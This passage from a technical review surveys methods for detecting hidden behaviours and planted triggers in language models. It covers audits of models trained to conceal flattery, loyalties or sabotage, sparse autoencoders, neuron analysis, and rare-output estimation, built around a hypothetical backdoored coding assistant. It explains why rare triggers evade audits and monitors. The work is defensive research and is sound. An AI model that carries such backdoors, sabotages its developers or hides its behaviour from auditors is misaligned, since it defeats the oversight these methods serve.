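A larger test was less encouraging. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to secret political loyalties, and trained them not to admit to it. They gave an AI investigator different tools and up to ten guesses at each model's behaviour. When it could only chat with the model, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%, mostly through large gains on models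 trained on documents describing their behaviour. SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model.

The SAE tool used 50 generic prompts, chosen without regard to the behaviour being investigated. A latent for a secret political loyalty might never activate if none of the prompts concerned politics. The tool also took the 50 strongest latents on each token and discarded tokens where those latents did not share a theme, because the mismatch probably reflected noise. This second form of compression could also lose a trigger feature. If 49 latents concerned Python syntax and one responded to a strange phrase, the shared theme would be Python, and the latent for the phrase could be missed.

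Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since flattery appears in many ordinary answers and the investigator often identified it through chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes underused a tool, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to guess correctly from the evidence. An SAE can therefore have the right latent without helping the audit.

Auditors can also lose evidence when they summarise behaviour instead of activations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, scored each one and wrote an overall report. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

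The automated report and average scores exposed only one of the three. Transcripts from the other two also contained clear examples of sabotage, and even statements of intent, but their average scores were no higher than those of the harmless models. If five transcripts out of 2,100 each scored nine points higher than usual, the average would rise by only about 0.02. But the individual transcript scores were almost always right, and the human auditor correctly identified all five models by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

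This audit was easier than searching for a secret phrase, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. But the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the audit harder. All three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores if compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Rare in which data?

The same model can show a behaviour often on one dataset and almost never on another. Gulati and Raval's mildest fine-tuning produced a model that scored 39.1 for misalignment on questions about images and only 1.2 on text. An analyst who studied it using only text would have called the behaviour rare. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models misbehaved mainly on tasks related to Anthropic, and two of them committed obvious sabotage on less than 1% of coding tasks from ordinary users.

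An analyst can therefore make a feature less rare by changing the data. Suppose the coding assistant's trigger phrase appears only in coding requests, which make up 1% of the tokens in general use. In a dataset of coding requests alone, the phrase would occur on one token in 10,000 instead of one in a million. Any variance from its activations would be about 100 times as large, and an SAE trained on the new data would gain about 100 times as much from a latent for it. This may not be enough, since adding the right prompts in the harmful-intent experiment did not give those SAEs a clean latent.

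The best place to look for a planted trigger may be the data used to plant it. In the German experiment, about one training example in 21 mentioned Michael, even if the name rarely appears in later use. A developer who kept the fine-tuning data could compare the model's activations on it before and after training, as Wang and colleagues did, or train an SAE on it. Someone who downloads the finished model usually has neither the data nor the trigger phrase, and can only guess which kinds of prompt would contain the trigger more often.

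## Which methods recover rare features?

Some methods for recovering rare features start from examples of a concept, such as samples of insecure code. Others use only the model, or the model and an earlier version of it, so they could in principle find a trigger that nobody suspected.

### Training a sparse autoencoder on selected text

An ordinary SAE uses its latents for the features that most reduce its average loss over its training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) changed the text over which that loss is averaged. To train a specialised SAE, they start with a small sample of text on a chosen subject, called the seed. They use a search program to find similar passages in a large body of text like the model's pretraining data, then continue training a general-purpose SAE on those passages.

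For physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens from research papers, and the search returned 13.9 million tokens of web pages. The SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on activations from a small Gemma model. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword. The SAE trained on keyword results did poorly on physics questions written in a different format. So did an SAE trained repeatedly on the seed, probably because it had learned the format of the papers.

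Muhamed and colleagues tested whether rare concepts had gained latents. They listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promoted in the model's output, then counted how many of the rare tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered considerably more of these tokens, including many physics terms, than an SAE given extra training on general web text. They found the same for toxic language. However, the test counts single tokens, so it would miss a rare phrase made of common words.

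The specialised SAE has no more latents than the general one. Any latent that comes to represent a physics concept no longer represents what it did before, so an analyst would need to keep both SAEs.

An analyst investigating the sabotaging coding assistant could use insecure code as the seed. The search would find more insecure code, but it would find the trigger phrase only if the searched text contained it. If someone planted the phrase during fine-tuning and kept the data private, the analyst would have no text containing the phrase to search.

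### Weighting the worst errors

Even within selected text, an average loss favours the subject's common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big)$$

Here *L*ᵢ is the ordinary SAE loss on token *i*, *N* is the number of tokens in a training batch, and *t* is the tilt. The formula approaches the average loss as *t* approaches zero and the largest loss in the batch as *t* grows.

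Suppose an SAE has losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 on a batch of four tokens, and a second SAE has a loss of 2.5 on each. The first has the lower average, at 2. With a tilt of 1, however, its loss is

$$\log\frac{3e + e^5}{4} \approx 3.67$$

while the second SAE's is still 2.5, so the tilted loss prefers the second. With a tilt of 10, the first SAE's loss rises to 4.86, close to its worst case of 5.

The tilt also changes how much each token influences training. A token's weight is *e*^(*tL*ᵢ) divided by the sum of that quantity over the batch. The badly reconstructed token has a quarter of the weight in ordinary training and 95% with a tilt of 1.

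For the physics SAEs, each batch contained 4,096 tokens. If one token in a batch contained the trigger phrase and had a loss 1 higher than all the others, a tilt of about 8.3 would give that token half the batch's weight. But only about one batch in 244 would contain the phrase. In the other batches, the tilt would emphasise whatever the SAE reconstructed worst. Muhamed and colleagues used tilts as high as a billion, which in effect trains on only the worst token in each batch. That token might contain a feature the SAE was missing, but it might also be garbled text, or have the kind of error that larger dictionaries did not reduce in Engels and colleagues' experiments.

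In a tiny model trained on children's stories, tilting reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, higher tilts covered more rare tokens. The latents were often broader, so they are better for detecting that something rare is present than for isolating it. Muhamed and colleagues suggest labelling the latents associated with rare concepts in advance and investigating when one becomes strongly active. Tilted training also takes more computation and can be numerically unstable.

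### A test on gender bias

Muhamed and colleagues also tried specialised SAEs on a practical task, though it concerned gender bias rather than dangerous behaviour. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They specialised the SAEs on 8 million tokens, retrieved using only five example biographies, and then set to zero the latents that contributed most to the classifier's use of gender.

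Each classifier's score is its lowest accuracy across four groups: male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The original classifier scored 24.4%, and one trained on balanced data scored 91.9%.

| SAE used to find the gender latents | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
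| Specialised, starting from the cut SAE | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialised SAE's advantage of 12.5 percentage points almost disappears once the classifier is retrained. The lower two rows are more relevant to missing features. Muhamed and colleagues removed seven eighths of the latents to imitate an SAE that lacks the latents an analyst needs, and training on selected text recovered most of the loss. But gender is a common feature of biographies, and they used labelled biographies to decide how many latents to remove.

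### Reading the strongest activations

An analyst can also miss a feature by averaging its activations. If the trigger feature reaches a strength of 10 on one token of a 1,000-token program and is zero elsewhere, its average is 0.01 but its maximum is 10.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that a concept's strongest activations are the most reliable evidence that the concept is present. They built directions for labelled concepts, such as objects in photographs and emotions in text, and scored every token (in an image, a small patch) by how far its activation pointed along the direction. In one set of photographs, at most about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. Yet most images containing the concept had at least one token above that level.

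They therefore used only the highest scores to decide whether a concept was present. On a standard set of photographs, this method had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over tokens and 0.69 for asking the model. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is the best possible result. For emotions in text, using the highest scores gave an F1 of 0.45, and averaging gave 0.28.

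Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention heads that both look for a concept and write it back into the activations. In a simplified model of such a head, the gap Δ between two tokens' scores grows at each layer:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = (1 + \lambda\gamma V)\,\Delta$$

γ measures how strongly the head looks for the concept, λ measures how strongly it writes the concept, and *V* measures how much the scores vary among the tokens it attends to. When a few tokens score far above the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest. After many layers, attention concentrates on the extreme tokens, and the relative differences between their scores shrink.

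The "tail" here means a concept's strongest tokens, not rare concepts. Building the direction and setting the threshold both required labelled examples. A rare trigger would also need a much stricter threshold, because by definition 2% of tokens without the concept exceed the 98th percentile, or about 20 in a 1,000-token program.

Recovery also depends on having the right examples. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a direction to the models' activations. A direction derived from the generic questions that Anthropic had used for its sleeper-agent probes worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but they point out that a user would not know the trigger.

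### Learning rare features faster

Methods that need no examples of the target can still make a general SAE better at learning rare features. We saw earlier that ordinary gradient descent learns a latent's direction at a speed proportional to the feature's frequency *p*. Vafaii and colleagues designed their method, BeFOND, to remove this dependence. It divides each adjustment by a quantity that is roughly proportional to *p* for a rare feature, so that

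$$e^{-\eta p t} \quad\text{becomes}\quad e^{-\eta t}$$

They proved that rare and common features then learn at the same rate once the SAE is close to the solution.

BeFOND also has no encoder. It finds the active latents by repeated adjustment, and when one latent already accounts for part of an activation, overlapping latents are less likely to be counted as active. This should help when a common feature and a rare one point in similar directions, but it takes more computation per token than a single encoder pass.

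On a Gemma model, BeFOND with 524,000 latents matched Google DeepMind's public SAEs at detecting single concepts after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the public SAEs. BeFOND's results kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 latents, while those of the other SAEs mostly levelled off. But training on fewer tokens also means seeing fewer examples of a rare feature. The trigger phrase would occur about six times in 6 million tokens and 8,000 times in 8 billion. The concepts in the detection test are far more common than the trigger phrase.

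### Nested dictionaries

A larger dictionary can reach rarer features, but it also gives an SAE more opportunities to split and absorb common ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the latents in the larger SAE represented new concepts. Their own design, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. The main part of the loss is

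$$\sum_{m}\big\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m}\big\|^2$$

where **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction that uses only the first *m* latents.

Suppose the nested sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. A latent among the first 1,000 improves all three reconstructions, so it lowers the loss three times as much as the same latent would among the last 12,000. Common features therefore take the early positions. A latent for the trigger feature would come near the end, if the SAE learned one at all, and would compete there much as it would in an ordinary SAE. The ordering does not help rare features and could slightly hurt them, because the early latents stay general and leave more detail of common concepts for the later ones to represent.

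Nesting does help with absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found an SAE latent that responded to "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In a larger SAE, the corresponding latent didn't respond to "Lily" because "Lily" had its own latent. A nested SAE also has to reconstruct "Lily" using only its small dictionary, which lacks the specific latent, so the general latent has to stay active. In the running example, a general latent for insecure code would be more likely to respond to the sabotage even if the sabotage had its own latent.

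On artificial data with nested features, a Matryoshka SAE separated general and specific features that an ordinary SAE mixed together. On a Gemma model, it had much less feature absorption, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that these SAEs perform as well or better as their dictionaries grow, but that nesting "does not fully resolve SAE pathologies". An analyst can therefore enlarge a nested dictionary to look for rare features with less risk of damaging the general latents.

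### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If the analyst has a copy of the model from before someone tampered with it, the search can concentrate on what changed. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. Each latent has a single strength *f*ᵢ but a separate direction for each model, and a common form of the loss is

$$\|\mathbf{x}^A-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A\|^2 + \|\mathbf{x}^B-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\big)$$

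Latents whose directions have almost no length in the original model seem to represent things that only the tampered model has, so the analyst could inspect those latents first.

However, the penalty can make shared features look new. As in an ordinary SAE, the best strength for a latent is λ/2 less than the true one, or zero if that is negative. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a feature has a strength of 1 in the tampered model and 0.04 in the original. The crosscoder gives it strengths of 0.95 and zero, so the feature looks like a product of the tampering even though it was already in the original model.

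The penalty is also the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. If a feature has a strength of 1 in both models, the penalty is 2λ either way, so a shared feature can appear as two latents that each seem to belong to one model. A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents removes this tie, because two latents use up more of the limit than one.

Neither correction helps with rarity, because a latent for the trigger feature still lowers the average loss only in proportion to how often the trigger phrase occurs in the crosscoder's training data.

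Comparing neurons avoids that problem, because a fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the original and the analyst can compare their weights directly. A change in the weights is present even if no dataset contains the phrase. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that such comparisons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models with planted backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up traits from seemingly unrelated data.

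They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. The sabotaging assistant might therefore have no new neuron for insecure code, only changed weights that activate an old one when the phrase appears. An analyst would have to look for changes in what activates a neuron as well as in what it does. The method also needs a clean copy of the model for comparison. If the trigger was already in the pretraining data, both versions would have learned it.

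### Breaking up the weights

Parameter decomposition, the method Braun and colleagues used, splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. The sabotage mechanism must therefore be somewhere among the components, even if it is rarely active. But it could share a component with a common mechanism, and if the trigger phrase never occurs in the data, the analyst will see only what the common mechanism does.

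To check a decomposition, an analyst can remove the components it treats as unused on an input and see whether the output changes. The result depends on which components the analyst removes. Suppose 40 such components do affect an output, with 20 raising it by 1 each and 20 lowering it by 1 each. Removing all 40 leaves the output unchanged, while removing each with probability one half typically changes it by about 3. An adversarial test, which searches for the most damaging combination, would remove only the 20 that raise the output, lowering it by 20.

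An adversarial test is therefore much better at exposing components that appear unused only because they cancel out. But the adversary chooses only components, so if no test input contains the trigger phrase, even the worst combination may reveal nothing about the sabotage. Finding it would require an adversary that could also search for inputs.

### Reading neurons directly

If single neurons are interpretable, as was argued in late 2026, a simpler remedy may be to read them directly. Neurons are already part of the network, so this doesn't depend on an SAE having learned the right latent. But an analyst still has to describe what each neuron does, and the description can leave out rare cases.

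Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a model with a million neurons, each with two poles, that last group would contain 40,000 to 80,000 poles. The estimate depends on how many weak activations the analyst counts.

A trigger could also activate a neuron that the analyst thinks they already understand. Cammarata describes neurons that grow offshoots during training, such as one that detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare "Tornado" mode. A planted phrase might become an offshoot of a neuron that mainly detects something harmless.

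Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe each neuron. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. If one in 10,000 of a neuron's responses came from the trigger phrase, leaving the phrase out of the description would lower this accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. The descriptions were most precise for strong activations, so a strong response to the phrase would be easier to describe if the phrase appeared in the data.

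Their agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Analysts can therefore search beyond an existing dataset. But an agent that starts from a description has little reason to look for a trigger that the description omits.

Looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output can reveal things that its inputs do not. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both to a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Similarly, an analyst might recognise a neuron that helps to write vulnerable code without seeing the phrase that activates it.

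Neurons chosen this way to detect harmful text generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An analyst without such examples could still use them. Larger models also take more work to analyse. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged.

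The choice of text remains a problem for all of these neuron studies. Replying to Cammarata and Tigges in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers originally hoped interpretability would help them anticipate harmful behaviour. A description based on ordinary text could be accurate for nearly everything a neuron does and still not help them anticipate such behaviour.

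### Describing activations without a fixed list

An SAE can detect only the features in its dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the dictionary with written descriptions. One language model turns an activation into text, a second turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original closely.

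This method has no fixed list of latents, so a rare feature doesn't need one of its own. If the trigger feature makes up a large part of an activation, mentioning it in the description should improve the reconstruction. But the first model must have learned to recognise the feature, and training again rewards average reconstruction, so the model may have had little training on anything so rare. Training also doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

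In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, investigators used the method's descriptions to find cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI investigators with this tool did better than those without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

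Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to break a whole model into understandable parts. It now concentrates on monitoring models for misaligned thoughts that they don't express, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. An investigation of causes starts from a known incident. A monitor could detect the coding assistant's internal response the first time someone used the phrase, but not earlier, because the activation would not yet have occurred.

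## Can an explanation bound the effect of what it leaves out?

The methods in the previous section make an explanation more likely to include a rare feature, but none guarantees it. An analyst who can't be sure of finding every feature might settle for a limit on how much the missing ones could change the model's behaviour, but the usual measures of accuracy don't provide one.

### Why a good average gives little protection

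Take an explanation with a mean squared error of *E*, and any group of inputs with total probability *p*. Squared errors are never negative, so that group can contribute at most the whole of *E* to the average. Its own mean error can therefore be as high as

$$\frac{E}{p}$$

If *E* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the limit is 10,000. This limit is weak because, in units where a typical activation vector has a squared length of 1, an explanation that left out the entire vector would have an error of only 1 on that token. To guarantee an error below 0.01 on the tokens with the trigger phrase, using the average alone, the analyst would have to reduce *E* to 0.00000001. Training on a tilted loss puts more weight on the worst errors, but only on those in the training data.

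Random testing has a similar weakness. If one input in a million contains the trigger phrase, the chance that a million random tests all miss it is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

A billion uses of the model would include about 1,000 with the phrase. An analyst who sees no failures in a million tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

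The analyst could instead measure a sparse autoencoder's error on every token while the model is in use. If the autoencoder had no latent for a strong trigger feature, the error would jump when someone typed the trigger phrase. But a small error can have a large effect if a later layer amplifies it, so the analyst also needs to know how the omitted part affects the output.

### The bound that scale-aware interpretability seeks

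In February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues proposed scale-aware interpretability, a research agenda for finding such bounds using ideas from renormalization. The method they want would take a set of features, a cutoff between fine and coarse features, and one or more observables, each with an error budget. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they affect the observables, and a bound on the influence of everything it discarded.

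They call the property behind this bound separation of scales. If *c* stands for the coarse features that the explanation keeps and *f* for the fine ones it discards, an observable *X* has this property when

$$|X(c,f)-X(c,f')| \le \varepsilon$$

for all permitted values *f* and *f*′ of the discarded features.

In the running example, *X* could be the margin by which the coding assistant scores a secure line of code higher than a vulnerable one. If the margin is 2 and ε is 0.5, no change in the discarded features can make the assistant choose the vulnerable line. The analyst would not need to know the trigger phrase, or even that there was one. If the discarded features included the trigger feature, no correct proof could give so small an ε, and failure to find such a proof would be a reason to look further.

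It is hard to prove a useful bound for a deep network. One simple approach is to multiply the maximum amplification of each layer. If every layer could double a change, the bound for 30 layers would be about a billion times the original change, which is far too loose. Physicists often avoid this problem by relying on locality, meaning that parts of a system interact mainly with their neighbours. This limits how far a small disturbance can spread. Neural networks have no agreed equivalent of distance. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that "nearby" could refer to neighbouring tokens, to the structure of language, or to similar internal representations.

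They also consider a weaker, probabilistic bound that is easier to achieve than a strict limit on every discarded component. The difference matters for rare features. A bound that holds on 99.99% of inputs could fail on every input that contains the trigger phrase, because those inputs are only 0.0001% of the total.

Researchers could test for separation of scales by disturbing the discarded directions and checking whether the observable stays within its error budget. Random disturbances would be a poor test for a trigger feature because they spread across many directions. If an analyst keeps 100 of GPT-2's 768 directions, a random disturbance among the other 668 would typically have only about 4% of its length along any particular one. Searching for the most damaging disturbance would be more informative, but it might also find combinations of activations that no real input produces.

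### How the agenda could fail

Greenspan and colleagues give four reasons why discarding small components might change an observable. The method may have used a scale that doesn't match how the network organises information, or put the cutoff at the wrong resolution. Its measure of relevance may not fit the level of detail the computation requires. It may also have discarded a dangerously irrelevant feature, one that is small but can't safely be set to zero, like *u* in Landau theory.

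All four become visible only when the observable changes. Revealing the trigger feature requires a test that includes the phrase or a proof that covers untested inputs. Until then, a dangerously irrelevant feature looks the same as a truly negligible one. Greenspan and colleagues conclude from this case that researchers need to choose observables that properly constrain the features.

They acknowledge other limits to the agenda. Researchers will have to find a network's natural scales largely by experiment. Networks may have nothing like the critical points that make renormalization powerful in physics, or may have them only in restricted settings. The tools might need too much compute to run on the largest models, and guarantees that hold in idealised cases may weaken in real ones.

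Greenspan and colleagues left the agenda's two planned products for future work. One is a toy model of how features combine and depend on scale, probably using artificial data with a known hierarchy. The other is a general-purpose tool that could eventually replace SAEs. Scale-aware interpretability is therefore a research programme that has not yet produced the intended bound for any large model.

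### Who decides which effects matter?

A critic in an online discussion of renormalization for AI objected that nothing inside a network determines which of its effects matter. The closest thing is the effect on the network's predictions, but many changes in predictions are unimportant. A chatbot might digress and then return to the subject, and an explanation that ignored the digression could still be good. The consequences people care about happen outside the network, where they are harder to measure. The critic added that if researchers could measure those consequences well, they might not need elaborate interpretability methods to understand them.

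The agenda's answer is that relevance depends on the chosen observables, as it does in physics. This largely accepts the objection, because the analyst has to supply the observables and the error budget. Physicists can choose theirs from a well-established list, but nobody has a complete list of the dangerous things an AI model might do.

A bound may not cover a danger that the analyst hasn't listed. For example, the analyst of the coding assistant might choose "the code contains a security hole" as the observable and prove a tight bound for it. But in this version, the trigger phrase makes the assistant write secure code and then advise the programmer to delete the company's backups. The bound is correct but offers no protection against that advice. The analyst can prove a bound without knowing the trigger in advance, but has to name the kind of harm it should cover.

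The analyst could choose a broader observable by requiring the explanation to match the model's whole output distribution on every input, so that the probability of any reply, or group of replies, differs by at most ε. This would cover harms that nobody had named. However, small differences accumulate over a long reply. If the distributions for each token can differ by 0.1%, those for a 1,000-token reply can differ by as much as 63%. Keeping the total difference to 0.1% would require a limit of about one in a million per token. An explanation that accurate on every input would probably have to keep almost everything the network does, so it would compress the network very little.

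### Testing circuits on their worst inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured how badly three published circuits fail outside the average case. Each circuit was supposed to explain how a small language model performs one task. In the indirect-object task, the model reads that Mary and John went somewhere and that John gave an object to someone, and has to answer "Mary". In the docstring task, it names the next parameter in the description of a Python function. In the greater-than task, it completes a sentence about an event by giving an end year later than the start year.

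They ran each circuit on 1,000 prompts. To switch off the rest of the model, they replaced its activations with those from another prompt, trying 1,000 replacements for each original prompt. They calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is zero when the two are identical.

| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst of a million pairs |
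|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Assuming natural logarithms, the divergence would be 5.15 if the model gave a word a probability of 1 and the circuit gave it a probability of about one in 170. It would be 14.64 if the circuit's probability were about one in two million.

The worst cases for the indirect-object circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the prompt mentions a romantic object. The prompts used only eight different objects, so these inputs were not unusual. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt did not contain that word.

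The greater-than circuit was more reliable. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. As we would expect, its largest errors occurred when the original year was late in the century and the replacement year was early.

This test was harsher than the ones the circuits' developers had used. In the original indirect-object data, for example, the two prompts had the same object and place, whereas here they could differ. The harsher test probably explains part of the high average divergence as well as the extreme cases.

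The worst result from a million pairs is also not an upper limit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived a formula for the number of samples needed to set an upper limit on a chosen percentile. For 99.9% confidence about the 99.9th percentile, with a small margin, the formula requires 31,236 independent samples. By the same reasoning, an analyst would need about three million samples to be 95% confident of a limit that only one input in a million exceeds. The inputs that exceed it could still include every use of the trigger phrase.

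### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Other researchers estimate how often the model itself produces a rare output, without first explaining how the model works. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models with one, two and four layers. They chose tokens that were the model's top prediction on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs. They measured the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion inputs, but limited each estimation method to 65,536.

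Their most successful approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output likely, samples those more often, and corrects for the bias. The estimate from *n* samples is

$$\hat{P}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C(x_i)$$

Here *p* is the ordinary probability of an input, *q* is its probability under the biased sampling, and *C* is 1 if the output occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose the analyst knew the trigger phrase and included it in one sample out of ten instead of one in a million. In 1,000 samples, the sabotage would occur about 100 times, and each occurrence would have a weight of 0.00001. The estimate would be about one in a million, which matches the true rate.

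The method depends on finding inputs that produce the output, so Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's activations. Their main version splits each activation vector into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them to make billions of artificial activations from thousands of real ones. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because extrapolation can work where a search can't. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a secure hash function produce a chosen output, but anyone can easily calculate how often a random input would do so.

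A secret phrase could be just as hard to find, and extrapolation can also miss planted triggers. If none of the sampled inputs contains the phrase, the trigger feature is inactive in all of them, so recombining their activations would not reveal what happens when the feature is active.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) questioned how Wu and Hilton had ranked the methods. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an analyst would not normally know. Without this adjustment, input searches often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu developed a method that works in activation space, moving towards the rare output in stages and multiplying the probabilities of the stages. Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, would give an estimate of one in a million.

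This method beat or tied with the others when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method with that bias may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks. Their own method depends on an approximate model of how activations are distributed, and they traced some of its large underestimates to errors in the tails of that approximation.

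Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, came closer to deriving probabilities from a network's weights. They calculated the means, covariances and some higher-order statistics of the network's activations, layer by layer, without running any inputs through it. Ordinary sampling with 5,700 samples is uninformative about probabilities much below one in 5,700. With about the same computing power, their method estimated probabilities 100 times lower than that with an error of less than 30%.

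These networks had random weights and received Gaussian inputs. Trained networks and networks designed to defeat the method remain open problems. The team thinks both cases will probably require information about how the weights were trained or chosen, which someone who downloads a tampered model usually lacks. The method also leaves out most higher-order statistics, where a feature active one time in a million differs most from a Gaussian variable.

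### Rare answers to ordinary requests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied rare harmful answers that arise from random sampling, without a trigger. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama 3.1 8B always output its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

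They estimated these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs by steering the model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, sampling from that version and correcting for the bias. They also found that rewording a request could greatly change the estimate. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a probability of just under one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but 19% for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another, even without a planted trigger.

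*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) partly tests what happens when someone defines the danger too narrowly. The researchers estimated how often a small model would write a toxic story, then lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic. This raised the true probability from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. To estimate the new probability, they reused the samples that each method had collected for the original definition. Two methods that had aimed their sampling at the original kind of toxicity, including the one from Angell and colleagues, underestimated the new probability by about 60%.

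Liu and colleagues' own method was off by only 1% to 14%. It generates text only from the original model, pausing at intervals to copy the unfinished stories that seem likely to become toxic and drop some of the others. It tracks how much probability each copy represents, so it can give an unbiased estimate for any definition of harm chosen later.

An unbiased estimate can still be useless if the method collects very few relevant samples. In another test, Liu and colleagues grouped the unfinished stories at random instead of by how promising they looked. The true probability was about one in 80,000, but the estimate was zero in 91% of runs. Something similar could happen when estimating a harm unrelated to the one that guided the sampling. Lowering a toxicity threshold is also a smaller change than discovering a new kind of danger.

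These methods are recent, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as still in its infancy.

### Forecasting behaviour at deployment scale

Developers usually test a model on far fewer requests than it will receive after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the larger number's worst cases from the smaller number. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a particular behaviour. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities tended to grow predictably with the number of queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that only one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

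$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants *C* and *k* come from the ten highest values in the test set. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. The left-hand side then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, one query in a million will have a probability above about 5%.

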